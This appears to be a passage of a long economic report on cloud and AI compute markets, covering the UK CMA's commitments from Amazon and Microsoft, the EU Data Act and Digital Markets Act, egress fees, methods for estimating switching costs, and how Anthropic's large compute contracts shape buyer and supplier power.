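The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. It accepted that some prices had fallen and that customers valued the companies' innovation. Both companies can also point to rising investment, but their claims about it don't explain why competition hadn't reduced their returns, as strong competition normally would.

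When Amazon introduced free transfers for departing customers in 2024, it said over 90% of customers already paid nothing to send data out because they stayed within the free allowance. This statistic has the same weakness as the CMA's figure for switching. Most customers are small, so 90% of them could hold only a tiny fraction of the data.

Microsoft has a better argument about Google, whose share had grown since 2020. Amazon has about 28% of the worldwide market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14% (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). Still, in the CMA's figures, Google's share of infrastructure services was at most a third of Amazon's or Microsoft's.

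The CMA's assessment of AI now looks less accurate. In mid-2025 it concluded that AI hadn't yet materially changed competition in the cloud, though it expected AI to matter more later. By mid-2026, Anthropic alone had promised cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What Amazon and Microsoft agreed to change

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose specific rules on each company. The CMA's board chose a softer approach. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, set out changes that the two companies had offered to make. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

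All three large providers had already promised in early 2024 to let departing customers take their data for free. The new terms extend Amazon's free period from 90 days to 180 and Microsoft's from 60 days to 180. A customer can now qualify by leaving a single service, and Microsoft's offer also covers transfers over its faster private network. For customers who use several clouds at once, both companies promised to charge no more than the transfers cost them.

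Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* describes the commitments as non-binding. The CMA can't fine either company for breaking them. But both agreed to write the new terms on fees into British customers' contracts, so a customer should be able to enforce them in court. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs Civo, a smaller British cloud provider that competes with both companies and would gain from stricter rules, says voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact".

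The CMA reviewed progress on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*, reports that both companies had dropped the fees they charged customers for leaving and had begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems. In November it asked developers for evidence on both problems by 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation.

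The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's software, where it saw no material progress on licensing. It proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software in October and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

### The right to leave under the EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act gives cloud customers a legal right to switch provider. Its main rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover most cloud providers with customers in the EU, whatever their size.

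| Question | British commitments | EU Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Amazon and Microsoft | Most cloud providers with customers in the EU |
| How much notice must a customer give? | Not covered | Two months at most |
| How long may the move take? | Transfers are free for at least 180 days | Normally 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 isn't technically feasible; the customer may extend it once |
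| What may the provider charge for the switch? | Nothing for moving the data | No more than its costs, and nothing from 12 January 2027 |
| What may it charge for transfers between clouds in parallel use? | No more than its costs | No more than its costs |
| May it charge a penalty for leaving early? | Not covered | Yes |

The last row matters most to anyone with a long contract. The Data Act allows fixed-term contracts, but customers can still switch before the term ends by giving two months' notice. They may have to pay an early-termination penalty, because the Act expressly excludes these penalties from its definition of switching charges, and the January 2027 ban covers only switching charges.

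Suppose a company signs a three-year contract at $10 million a year and gives notice after the first year. With two months' notice and a 30-day move, it leaves after 15 months, with 21 months left on the contract. A penalty of 20% of the remaining payments would cost it $3.5 million, and a penalty of 100% would cost $17.5 million, the same as it would have paid to stay.

The Act requires providers to tell customers about such penalties before they sign. It also forbids commercial and contractual obstacles to switching, and a customer could argue that a 100% penalty is one. The provider would answer that the law allows penalties and that the customer received a discount for committing to the full three years. The Act sets no percentage at which a penalty becomes an obstacle, so a court may have to decide.

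### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to receive this status. Both companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood notes that the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

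The law normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mainly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count, and neither cloud reached the thresholds. The Commission therefore opened market investigations in November 2025. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the Commission told the companies its preliminary view that businesses depend heavily on both clouds, that proprietary technology makes them hard to leave, and that investment in AI is strengthening this position.

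KBY Technologies' *EU Digital Markets Act* (2026), citing the news site Thurrott, reports that Amazon called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law" and is preparing to contest it. Microsoft again objected that the regulator had overlooked Google.

It isn't yet clear what the two companies will have to change. Kirkwood points to one article that protects users' ability to switch between applications on a gatekeeper's platform and another that requires continuous access to their data. Few of the law's other articles suit cloud services, because legislators wrote them mainly for app stores, search engines and social networks. A third investigation, into whether the law can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, is still open.

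One article could affect long contracts more than either of those. It forbids a gatekeeper from setting disproportionate "general conditions" for ending a service. Amazon's standard cancellation terms are clearly general conditions, but a clause it negotiated with one customer may not be.

### Should taking data out be free?

An egress fee above cost works like a tax on using a rival. In the retailer's case, Google has to be better or cheaper than Amazon's analysis tools by more than $166,000 a year to win the work. The fee also protects Amazon's other prices, since a customer that can't leave cheaply has less bargaining power. Because moving data in is free, a new customer may not notice the fee until it has a lot of data to move out.

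The usual defence of exit fees is that networks cost money. Cloud providers send out far more data than they take in, so outgoing traffic determines how much network capacity they have to build. If transfers were free, some customers would send data back and forth needlessly. These reasons justify a fee that covers the provider's cost, but not a larger one.

Providers might also make up for lost egress fees by raising other prices. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who each pay $100,000 a year for computing and storage, and 100 of them also pay $50,000 a year each in egress fees. A ban on those fees would cost the provider $5 million a year, which it could recover by raising its other prices by 5%.

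| Type of customer | Bill before the ban | Bill after a 5% price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 900 that move little data | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| 100 that move a lot | $150,000 | $105,000 |

Nine customers in ten would then be worse off, at least at first. But the provider may be unable to raise its prices that much. Customers who can leave for free are more likely to do so when prices rise, which pushes prices down. However, these customers are also worth less to a provider, so providers may offer new customers smaller discounts and fewer free credits. A ban could therefore raise prices for new customers while lowering them for existing ones, as Farrell and Klemperer's work on switching costs implies.

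*The Economics of the Cloud* (2024), by Gary Biglaiser, Jacques Crémer and Andrea Mantovani, discusses egress fees and proposes lines of research, but doesn't measure how a ban would affect prices. To illustrate what is at stake, the CMA calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% too high, but it didn't estimate that prices were in fact 5% too high.

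The Data Act's compromise fits these arguments fairly well. It bans charges for leaving a cloud, and because customers rarely leave, free transfers should waste little network capacity. Providers may still charge at cost for traffic between clouds, which is constant and could grow without limit if it were free. In September 2025 Google went further and stopped charging British and EU customers for many transfers between clouds. As the smallest of the three, Google has the most to gain when customers use several clouds.

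### What changes for a buyer of AI capacity

Egress fees barely matter to a large AI developer. For the developer renting 100 megawatts, they made up less than 0.1% of the price of switching provider.

The Data Act's right to leave on two months' notice could matter much more, but the largest AI contracts mostly fall outside it. Many are between American companies for American sites. Leases of chips and buildings, such as Anthropic's $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, aren't cloud services. The Act also covers only services that give access to a "shared pool" of computing resources, and a provider could argue that a cluster reserved for one customer isn't shared.

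Even if the Act covers a cluster, the ban on switching charges doesn't apply to a service that the provider has mostly custom-built for one customer and doesn't sell in its catalogue. The right to give notice would still apply. A French developer with a dedicated cluster might therefore be able to leave with two months' notice but still owe most of its minimum payments as a penalty.

The British findings are also a poor guide to AI capacity. The CMA decided that infrastructure built on AI chips wasn't a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and noted that a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, used it. Its conclusion that committed spending does no harm depends on rivals being able to win enough of each customer's work, and an AI developer may have much less work to offer them. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a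 year. Even if all of its compute spending, about $39 billion a year, had gone to those three companies, its demand would have been only 1.15 times its commitments.

The new rules may do more for AI developers' customers. A business that keeps its records with Amazon can now send them to a model on another cloud more cheaply. The Data Act probably covers online access to AI models. If so, a European business can also end a two-year contract for Claude with two months' notice, though it may owe a penalty. Anthropic's own minimum spending commitments wouldn't fall if such customers left, so easier switching could leave it with less revenue to cover its fixed costs.

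A rule that limited penalties to the provider's actual loss would help developers more than free data transfers. The developer in the earlier 100-megawatt example owed $3.3 billion for its last 33 months, at $12 million per megawatt-year. If the provider could re-let the cluster at $10.8 million, it would lose

*100 megawatts × 2.75 years × $1.2 million = $330 million*

or a tenth of what the developer owed. This is the efficient exit payment from Masten and Crocker's theory. In practice the two sides would argue about what price the provider could have got, and a bank deciding whether to finance the cluster would probably rather have the full minimum in writing.

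## Estimating switching costs from what customers do

Anyone with a developer's contracts and engineering budget can add up the developer's switching costs item by item. Outsiders usually know only which provider each customer used, and perhaps what it paid, so they have to infer switching costs from that information.

A low switching rate doesn't show that moving is expensive. Some large British customers told the CMA that they were satisfied and so had never considered leaving. If all providers charge the same prices, customers save nothing by moving, even when moving is free. And a customer that stays because its provider matched a rival's offer, after the customer threatened to leave, isn't counted as a switcher.

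### When a preference looks like a switching cost

Suppose two developers each rent a cluster from provider A for $100 million a year, on one-year contracts. Provider B offers a similar cluster for $90 million. The first developer could move for free, but A's chips suit its models better, which is worth $15 million a year to it. The second developer has no preference, but moving would cost it $15 million. If both look only one year ahead, both stay with A.

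To tell them apart, an analyst needs to see what happens after a temporary discount.

| Prices | Developer that prefers A | Developer that faces a moving cost |
|---|---|---|
| First year: A $100 million, B $90 million | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| Second year: A $100 million, B $80 million | Moves to B | Moves to B |
| Third year: both $100 million | Returns to A | Stays with B |

A regulator that made moving free in the first year would have changed only the second developer's choice.

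### Working back from prices and market shares

The simplest method needs only prices and market shares. Shy (2002), in *A quick-and-easy method for estimating switching costs*, assumes that each company charges as much as it can without tempting a rival to undercut it. To win A's customers, B would have to charge A's price minus the cost of leaving A. B would then have everyone's custom, but at that lower price. A's price is at its limit when B would earn the same either way:

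*B's price × B's customers = (A's price − cost of leaving A) × all customers*

Rearranging gives

*cost of leaving A for B = A's price − B's share of the two companies' customers × B's price*

If A charges $12 million per megawatt-year and has 60% of the customers, and B charges $11 million and has 40%, the cost of leaving A is

*$12 million − 0.4 × $11 million = $7.6 million per megawatt-year*

The same sum puts the cost of leaving B for A at $3.8 million.

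These figures are too high for an industry with expensive equipment, because the formula leaves out the supplier's own costs. Suppose serving a customer costs $9 million per megawatt-year, roughly IREN's spending on its Microsoft site spread over five years. With profit margins in place of prices, the formula puts the cost of leaving A at $3 million − 0.4 × $2 million, or $2.2 million. For two identical companies with equal market shares, the original formula gives a switching cost of half the price, even if both charge only what the service costs them.

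*Asymmetric switching costs can improve the predictive power of Shy's model* (Salies, 2012) examines Shy's results for Finnish banks in 1997. Shy estimated that leaving one bank for the smallest bank cost a customer $464, while moving the other way cost about $4.64. Shy had derived the model for equal switching costs, but Salies shows that it can also allow for unequal ones. Even so, a hundredfold gap is hard to believe for opening and closing the same kind of account. Salies also cites two laboratory experiments that gave little support to the model's pricing assumption.

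The method fails for large compute contracts because they have no single price. SpaceX charges Google about $11.50 per GPU-hour and originally charged Anthropic $5.27. If a rival with the same number of customers charged $6, the estimated cost of leaving SpaceX would be $8.50 per GPU-hour using Google's price or $2.27 using Anthropic's.

Minimum payments cause a deeper problem because a developer that owes three more years of rent may refuse even free capacity from a rival, in which case no rival will try to undercut its provider. The provider's current price then reflects competition when the contract was signed, but using it in the formula assumes that it reflects competition today. In a shortage, a rival may also have no chips for the customers it would win.

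### Separating habit from preference

Choice models follow the same customers over many purchases. For each purchase, the model gives every provider a score, and the customer is most likely to choose the one with the highest score:

*score = this customer's liking for the provider − b × price + h × (1 if it was the customer's last provider, otherwise 0)*

Here *b* measures how much customers care about price and *h* measures habit, which includes any cost of switching. Dividing *h* by *b* converts habit into money. If *h* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.04 per million dollars, having used a provider last time affects a customer's choice as much as a $15 million discount would. The model has to allow for some customers liking a provider more than others do, or the estimate of *h* will wrongly include those differences.

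Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, applied this kind of model to American households' purchases of orange juice and margarine. Supermarket prices change often, so the data contain many switches. The researchers allowed tastes to vary widely between households and still found an effect of habit, worth roughly 10% to 20% of the price.

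They checked the result by shuffling the order of each household's purchases. Shuffling leaves a household's tastes unchanged but breaks the link between one purchase and the next, so any effect of real habit should disappear, and it did. They also found that households that had changed brand because of a discount tended to stay with the new brand, like the second developer in the example, so a passing change in taste couldn't explain the habit.

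Estimates often go wrong in how they treat a customer's first recorded purchase. A customer that prefers provider A has probably been with A since before the data begin, and a model that treats that first choice as random can count the preference as habit. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common shortcuts could distort the estimate by a factor of 2 to 2.5. If the error were upwards, a habit worth $6 million could look like $15 million. Their correction assumes a settled market, which is plausible for margarine but not for AI chips.

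*Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) separates habit from preference more cleanly. A large American employer replaced its health plans and made every employee choose a new one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even though prices had changed. Handel could therefore compare the same people's choices with and without a default, and existing employees' choices with those of new employees, who had no existing plan. The average employee acted as if changing plans cost about $2,000.

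That figure reflects inattention as well as the trouble of switching. Inattention probably matters less when a company negotiates a billion-dollar contract, so the figure is a poor guide to switching costs for compute. The study's design is more useful, because cloud customers are also sometimes forced to choose, for example when a provider withdraws a service. Their choices then should be better evidence of their preferences than automatic renewals are.

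Sellers may also change their prices when customers can switch more easily. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates that inertia on California's public insurance exchange was worth 44% of the average premium, and that removing it would cut premiums by 13.2%. In Handel's setting, when individuals chose better plans, the cost of sick employees became harder to spread, which could leave people worse off overall. Cloud providers don't have that problem, but a study of switching still has to measure prices as well as how many customers leave.

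### A study of the British and European changes

Researchers can observe what customers do when a rule change lowers one part of the switching cost. The British commitments of March 2026 and the EU ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027 need separate studies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already made leaving free in 2024, so the British changes mainly affect customers that use several clouds at once, and the EU ban mainly affects customers of smaller providers that still charged for leaving.

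| | British commitments | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected customers | British customers of Amazon and Microsoft with a lot of stored data | EU customers of providers that still charged for leaving in 2026 |
| Comparison customers | Similar customers in Canada, and British customers with little data | Similar EU customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
| Baseline | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
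| Results counted from | November 2026 | April 2027 |
| Main outcome | Share of spending with a second provider | Share of customers that leave |
| Other outcomes | Data transferred between clouds, and prices | Prices, discounts and free credits |

The effect is the change among affected customers minus the change among comparison customers. If affected British customers raise the share of their spending with a second provider from 10% to 14%, and similar Canadian customers raise theirs from 10% to 12%, the estimated effect is two percentage points.

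The study should classify customers by how much data they stored before the change rather than by the fees they paid, because a customer can pay very little when the fees deter it from moving data. One customer told the CMA that egress fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, but the CMA's *Appendix O* notes that customers may limit how closely they connect their clouds because of the fees. In an earlier version of the appendix, a broadcaster said that before free switching it had expected to delete its archive rather than pay to move it, in which case it would have paid no fee.

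Few customers switch, so the study needs a large sample. If 1% of comparison customers leave in a year and the true rate for affected customers is 1.5%, the study needs about 7,700 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Data on how customers divide their spending among providers can reveal smaller shifts, because a customer can add a second provider without leaving the first.

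Customers may also delay moving until the ban begins. Suppose ten customers normally leave the affected EU providers each month, and six of the 20 who would have left in November and December wait for the ban. Then 14 leave in those two months and 26 in January and February, an apparent rise of 86%, although the four-month total is the same as usual. Ending the baseline in September and starting to count in April avoids most of this distortion.

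Long contracts have the opposite effect, because they delay the response. A customer with two years left on a minimum commitment may want to leave in January 2027 but stay until 2029. Researchers should therefore group customers by the date their contracts end and follow them for at least three years. Those whose contracts end soon after the change should respond first.

Providers might raise other prices to replace lost fees. If Amazon raised storage prices for all its British customers, comparing customers who store a lot of data with customers who store little would miss most of the increase, since both groups would pay it. The Canadian comparison would show it. Amazon and Microsoft also have a reason to delay any increase until after the CMA's next review in spring 2027.

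In the EU, the comparison group will be reliable for only a few months, because Amazon's and Microsoft's new duties as gatekeepers are due to take effect around June 2027 and could make their customers more likely to leave. After that, Google's customers would be the better comparison.

Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that removing egress fees does little for competition. The British study could test this if it measured whether customers used the new terms. Otherwise, a result near zero could mean either that fees don't matter or that few customers know the fees have been removed. The CMA found one customer that was leaving its provider but still paying standard fees, apparently without using the free programme.

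Even a well-measured effect would not show the whole switching cost. If abolishing a $50,000 fee makes 1% of customers leave, those customers were already within $50,000 of leaving. The other 99% could face remaining switching costs of $60,000 or $60 million, and the measured effect would be the same.

### How businesses move between AI models

The best evidence on AI buyers is about businesses that pay to use models, rather than developers that rent chips. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's Azure for July 2023 to June 2025 and public data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one connection.

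On Azure, the share of businesses using a single model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% two years later. But most businesses using several models gave more than 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues think most were experimenting. The figures may overstate loyalty, because Azure didn't offer Anthropic's models during that period and the data wouldn't include any use of Claude through another company.

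The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of use, and none of them had existed that February. Much of the switching was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Customers can therefore change models often while staying with the same developer.

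Demirer and colleagues also studied providers that run the same open models, which anyone can download. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more use. That is a weak response for a market where the models are identical and switching provider takes little more than changing a setting. It does not show that switching costs are large, because providers also differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's software also often chooses the provider automatically, so the estimate reflects the software's rules as well as customers' decisions.

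None of this measures the cost of changing chip providers. A business can switch models on Azure without changing cloud providers, or keep Claude and buy it through Amazon instead of Google. If it switches models, it has to test its instructions on the new one, but in neither case does it have to port the model's software or find thousands of chips.

The evidence on cloud spending is older. The CMA's customer lists end in 2023, before most of the large AI contracts.

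### Reading the contracts of the largest buyers

We can't learn much about OpenAI or Anthropic from a study that needs thousands of customers. With so few buyers, it makes more sense to read each contract for decisions that put a bound on the switching price.

**Renewal prices.** Suppose a developer renews 100 megawatts for three years at $13 million per megawatt-year, while new customers pay $12 million for the same chips. Over the three years, it pays $300 million more than a new customer would. If a rival had offered it the lower price, the developer must have expected moving to cost at least $300 million. This figure covers only porting, waiting and other costs of the move, because the old contract has ended and no payments remain. A renewal at the market price is weaker evidence, since the original contract may have fixed the renewal price.

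A developer that pays $200 million to end a contract early must expect to gain more than that plus the cost of moving. A decision to stay can also help estimate the cost of moving. From 2027, Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice. If another provider offered equivalent capacity for $200 million a month less and Anthropic still stayed for a year, moving would have to cost about $2.4 billion or more, unless Anthropic had some other reason to prefer SpaceX.

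Where a developer places new workloads shows how freely it can choose a provider when it has nothing to move. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three big clouds rose by at least $26.3 billion between September and November 2026. Microsoft had only 12% of the September total but got about 60% of the increase, while Amazon got none. Existing commitments evidently didn't tie Anthropic's new spending to its largest suppliers. But Microsoft may have had chips available sooner, and the figures leave out Anthropic's leases and its contracts with SpaceX.

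### The data a regulator would need

A regulator could carry out the studies and the contract readings with the following records.

| Record | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| The same identifier for each customer at every provider | To distinguish leaving from adding a second provider |
| Monthly use and payments, by service, chip type and country | To calculate the price paid and the share of spending with each provider |
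| Contract start and end dates, minimums, notice periods and exit payments | To know when the customer could leave and what it would owe |
| Discounts, prepayments and free credits | To compare renewal prices with new customers' prices |
| Data stored and moved out, with the fees charged | To identify the customers most affected by new rules |
| Rival offers, including price, delivery date and chip type | To know what the customer turned down |
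| Engineering time and parallel running costs for completed moves | To check the estimates against actual costs |

Providers already hold most of these records. Rival offers are harder to collect because the current provider may never have seen them, so the regulator would have to ask the buyers and the losing bidders. Without those offers, the regulator couldn't tell whether a customer stayed after refusing a better deal or was never offered one.

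## Whether long commitments give control to buyers or to suppliers

A commitment as large as Anthropic's $900.9 billion can be read in two opposite ways. One is that the developer controls the large amount of capacity it has under contract, and its rivals can use only what is left. The other is that the suppliers control the developer, because it has to keep paying them for years. Each reading depends on several conditions all being true.

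### Does a large buyer shut out its rivals?

Contracts can shut out rivals only if capacity is scarce, as it has been for much of the past three years. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one cloud company complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who received steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023, one cloud company couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts but couldn't sign long contracts. When rental prices rose again in 2026, Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

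The contract also has to keep other customers off the chips. A contract for a dedicated cluster does this, but one that only sets a minimum payment may not. If the developer draws on a shared pool, the provider can rent idle machines to other customers and still collect the minimum. The dollar value of a commitment can therefore overstate how much capacity it takes off the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. A rival looking for capacity cares more about who gets the new chips. Suppose the world's compute triples in a year, as it roughly did in 2025, while these two developers quadruple theirs. Their share of the added compute, in H100-equivalents, would be

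*(3 × 2.93 million) ÷ (2 × 16 million) ≈ 27%*

If two developers started with 20% of the total and kept growing that much faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the growth would have to slow well before then.

Whether rivals can find other capacity in time depends on who they are. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large fleets of AI chips, so Anthropic's contracts can't cut them off. OpenAI found new suppliers in Google and Amazon. Small developers are in a weaker position. In late 2023 some waited months to rent AI chips from the major clouds, and one told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. H100 rents fell during 2024, so the worst of that shortage was fairly short, but a start-up with a year's money in the bank could have failed before it ended.

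A developer that occupies capacity controls it only if it can also choose what the chips do. Anthropic can't redirect the machines that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers. If a contract forbids subletting, the developer also can't choose which rival gets its spare hours. The difference between occupying and controlling capacity matters less to the rival, which can't use an occupied chip no matter who decides what runs on it.

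The claim is therefore strongest for small developers during a shortage. It is weak for Anthropic's largest competitors, which have their own chips or enough money to sign long contracts too.

### A penalty that keeps out a cheaper supplier

A long contract can also shut out the supplier's rivals, as Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987). In their model, a buyer and its existing supplier don't yet know a new supplier's costs when they agree on a penalty the buyer must pay for leaving. The penalty lets the two of them take part of the newcomer's profit, but it sometimes keeps out one that could have done the work for less.

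Suppose a developer needs a 10-megawatt cluster next year, and supplying it would cost its existing provider $100 million. A new provider may enter the market. Its cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $90 million, and only that provider will know which. Without a contract, the new provider wins the work by charging just under $100 million.

The existing provider now offers a contract at $95 million, with a $45 million penalty if the developer leaves. To win the developer, the new provider must charge no more than $95 million − $45 million = $50 million.

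| Contract | New provider's cost | Who supplies the cluster | Developer pays in total | Existing provider's profit | New provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | New provider | $100 million | $0 | $50 million |
| None | $90 million | New provider | $100 million | $0 | $10 million |
| $45 million penalty | $50 million | New provider | $95 million | $45 million | $0 |
| $45 million penalty | $90 million | Existing provider | $95 million | −$5 million | $0 |

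The developer saves $5 million whatever happens, and the existing provider makes $20 million on average. The new provider loses $30 million on average, which is $5 million more than the other two gain together. That $5 million is wasted because, half the time, the existing provider spends $100 million on work that the new provider could have done for $90 million.

A penalty of $5 million would have avoided this waste by letting the new provider in at either cost. But the existing provider would then have made only $5 million on average, so it prefers the higher penalty.

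Richard Posner, a leading member of the Chicago school of antitrust, argued in 1976 that a monopolist wouldn't profit from contracts that charge customers for switching to a rival. He was criticising a 1922 Supreme Court decision against United Shoe Machinery, which leased machines on such terms. He reasoned that customers wouldn't help to strengthen a monopoly unless the monopolist compensated them for losing cheaper suppliers.

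This objection is correct if new providers compete with one another. Suppose there are two, and their costs are either both $50 million or both $90 million. They would bid the price down to their cost, so without a contract the developer would pay $70 million on average. The existing provider couldn't match that without losing money. Aghion and Bolton's reply applies when there is a single newcomer with a profit to lose. The compensation then comes out of the profit of the newcomer, who isn't present to object when the developer and the existing provider sign the contract.

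A stronger objection is that the parties can change the contract later. Suppose the new provider's cost is $90 million and it offers the cluster for $92 million. If the existing provider waives the penalty, the developer saves $3 million, the existing provider avoids a $5 million loss and the new provider makes a $2 million profit. A new provider that expects a waiver has no reason to cut its price to $50 million, even if its cost is that low, so the penalty brings in much less.

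*It Takes Three to Tango* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) tested this by paying Yale students to play the supplier, the buyer and the newcomer. When the supplier and buyer could renegotiate, they were more likely to agree on low penalties, and the newcomer was more likely to charge a high price. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) found that renegotiation alone removes Aghion and Bolton's result, but the result returns if the supplier can also invest in the relationship. A high penalty encourages the supplier to invest too much in cutting its costs, and the newcomer then has to offer a lower price to win the buyer.

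Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon don't fit the theory very well. Anthropic owes the whole minimum even if it buys elsewhere, so a new provider would have to give its capacity away to win the work that minimum covers. A penalty designed to take the newcomer's profit would be low enough to let some newcomers in. Lenders' preference for guaranteed revenue better explains such strict terms. The contracts also haven't stopped Anthropic from buying elsewhere. It signed them in March and April 2026 and had added SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda as providers by the end of August. These newcomers could win business because Anthropic's needs were growing.

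### Commitments that pay for new suppliers

Long commitments can also create suppliers. IREN, Hut 8 and TeraWulf all moved into AI data centres from cryptocurrency mining, and a customer's long-term promise makes it easier for such companies to borrow. IREN pays 1.9 percentage points less on the $3.6 billion it borrowed for its Microsoft contract than on a loan for projects with less creditworthy customers. At the higher rate, the Microsoft loan would have cost

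*$3.6 billion × 1.9% = $68 million more a year*

The comparison is rough because the two loans may differ in other ways. For a company without other income, the bigger benefit of a long contract is probably getting a loan at all. Even a long contract may not be enough to get one, as Nscale's search for financing shows.

Whether rivals benefit depends on what would have happened without the commitment. If nobody would have built a 100-megawatt site without Anthropic's commitment, Anthropic's use of it takes no capacity from anyone else. But if Nvidia is already selling every chip it can make, the chips for that site would have gone to another customer, and the contract mainly changes who gets them. In October 2024, Amazon told investors that the shortage was "really primarily chips". A commitment made during a chip shortage can therefore increase the number of suppliers while leaving less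 capacity for smaller developers.

The balance later improves for developers that could not have financed a site themselves. High demand gives chip makers a reason to expand, and a neocloud still has its building and staff when its first large contract ends, so it can offer capacity to these developers.

### Does a large buyer depend on its suppliers?

Long contracts give suppliers control over a developer only if leaving is expensive, the suppliers are free to make decisions that hurt the developer, and the developer lacks a good remedy. Anthropic's largest contracts differ on all three conditions.

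| Supplier | Is it expensive for Anthropic to leave? | What can the supplier do on its own? | What can Anthropic do if the supplier fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Amazon | Yes, it owes the remaining minimum | Little that would change the contract itself | Leave, if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach |
| Microsoft | Yes, for capacity it has received | Little that would change the contract itself | The same, and cancel capacity that hasn't arrived |
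| SpaceX, from early 2027 | No, it can give 90 days' notice | Take the chips back on 90 days' notice | Leave, but its other remedies aren't public |

Contracts that are expensive to leave tend not to give the supplier wide discretion. Google can't simply raise the price of capacity that Anthropic has already bought. SpaceX could demand a higher price next year, but Anthropic would be free to leave. That freedom is worth little in a shortage, when Anthropic might have no other supplier to turn to, so SpaceX's power over Anthropic comes mainly from market conditions.

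The remedies in every row of the table are weak, because cancelling a late cluster doesn't get the buyer any chips. In the earlier 100-megawatt example, each month without the cluster cost the developer $150 million more than the rent it saved. Only damages of about that size would have made up the loss, and standard service credits are usually much smaller.

Suppliers can also decide things the contract doesn't cover, such as who gets the next generation of chips. Anthropic has reduced this risk with software that decides which jobs run on which chips and clouds, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". Forlini reports that the software took years to build.

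Suppliers can also depend on buyers. If Anthropic stopped paying Amazon, Amazon would lose a customer whose minimum commitment equals about 19% of its cloud backlog. But a large cloud company has other uses for its machines. In an internal document quoted by the FTC, one provider reasoned that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could sell the capacity to others or use it itself. A neocloud with one large customer and a loan to repay does not have that security.

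### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute. Google and Amazon have also promised it more money under certain conditions, which Zinner describes based on the prospectus.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought under the 2026 agreements | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Further financing | Up to $20 billion | Up to $15 billion |
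| What releases the further financing | Conditions in certain compute agreements, and revenue targets | Compute-capacity milestones, $5 billion at a time |
| Limit on ownership | 14.99% | 12% |

The amounts vary between accounts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts Google's conditional funding at $30 billion. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* reported in April that Amazon might invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and capacity amounts in the public versions of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how hard the conditions are to meet.

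The shares that Google and Amazon bought carry no votes, and ownership limits keep both companies well short of a majority. But each investor can waive its own limit, so Anthropic can't rely on the limits alone to keep an investor's stake small. Amazon's limit has already stopped $6.2 billion of its older loans to Anthropic from turning into shares, because its stake would have exceeded 12%. When these loans fall due, Amazon can subtract them from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

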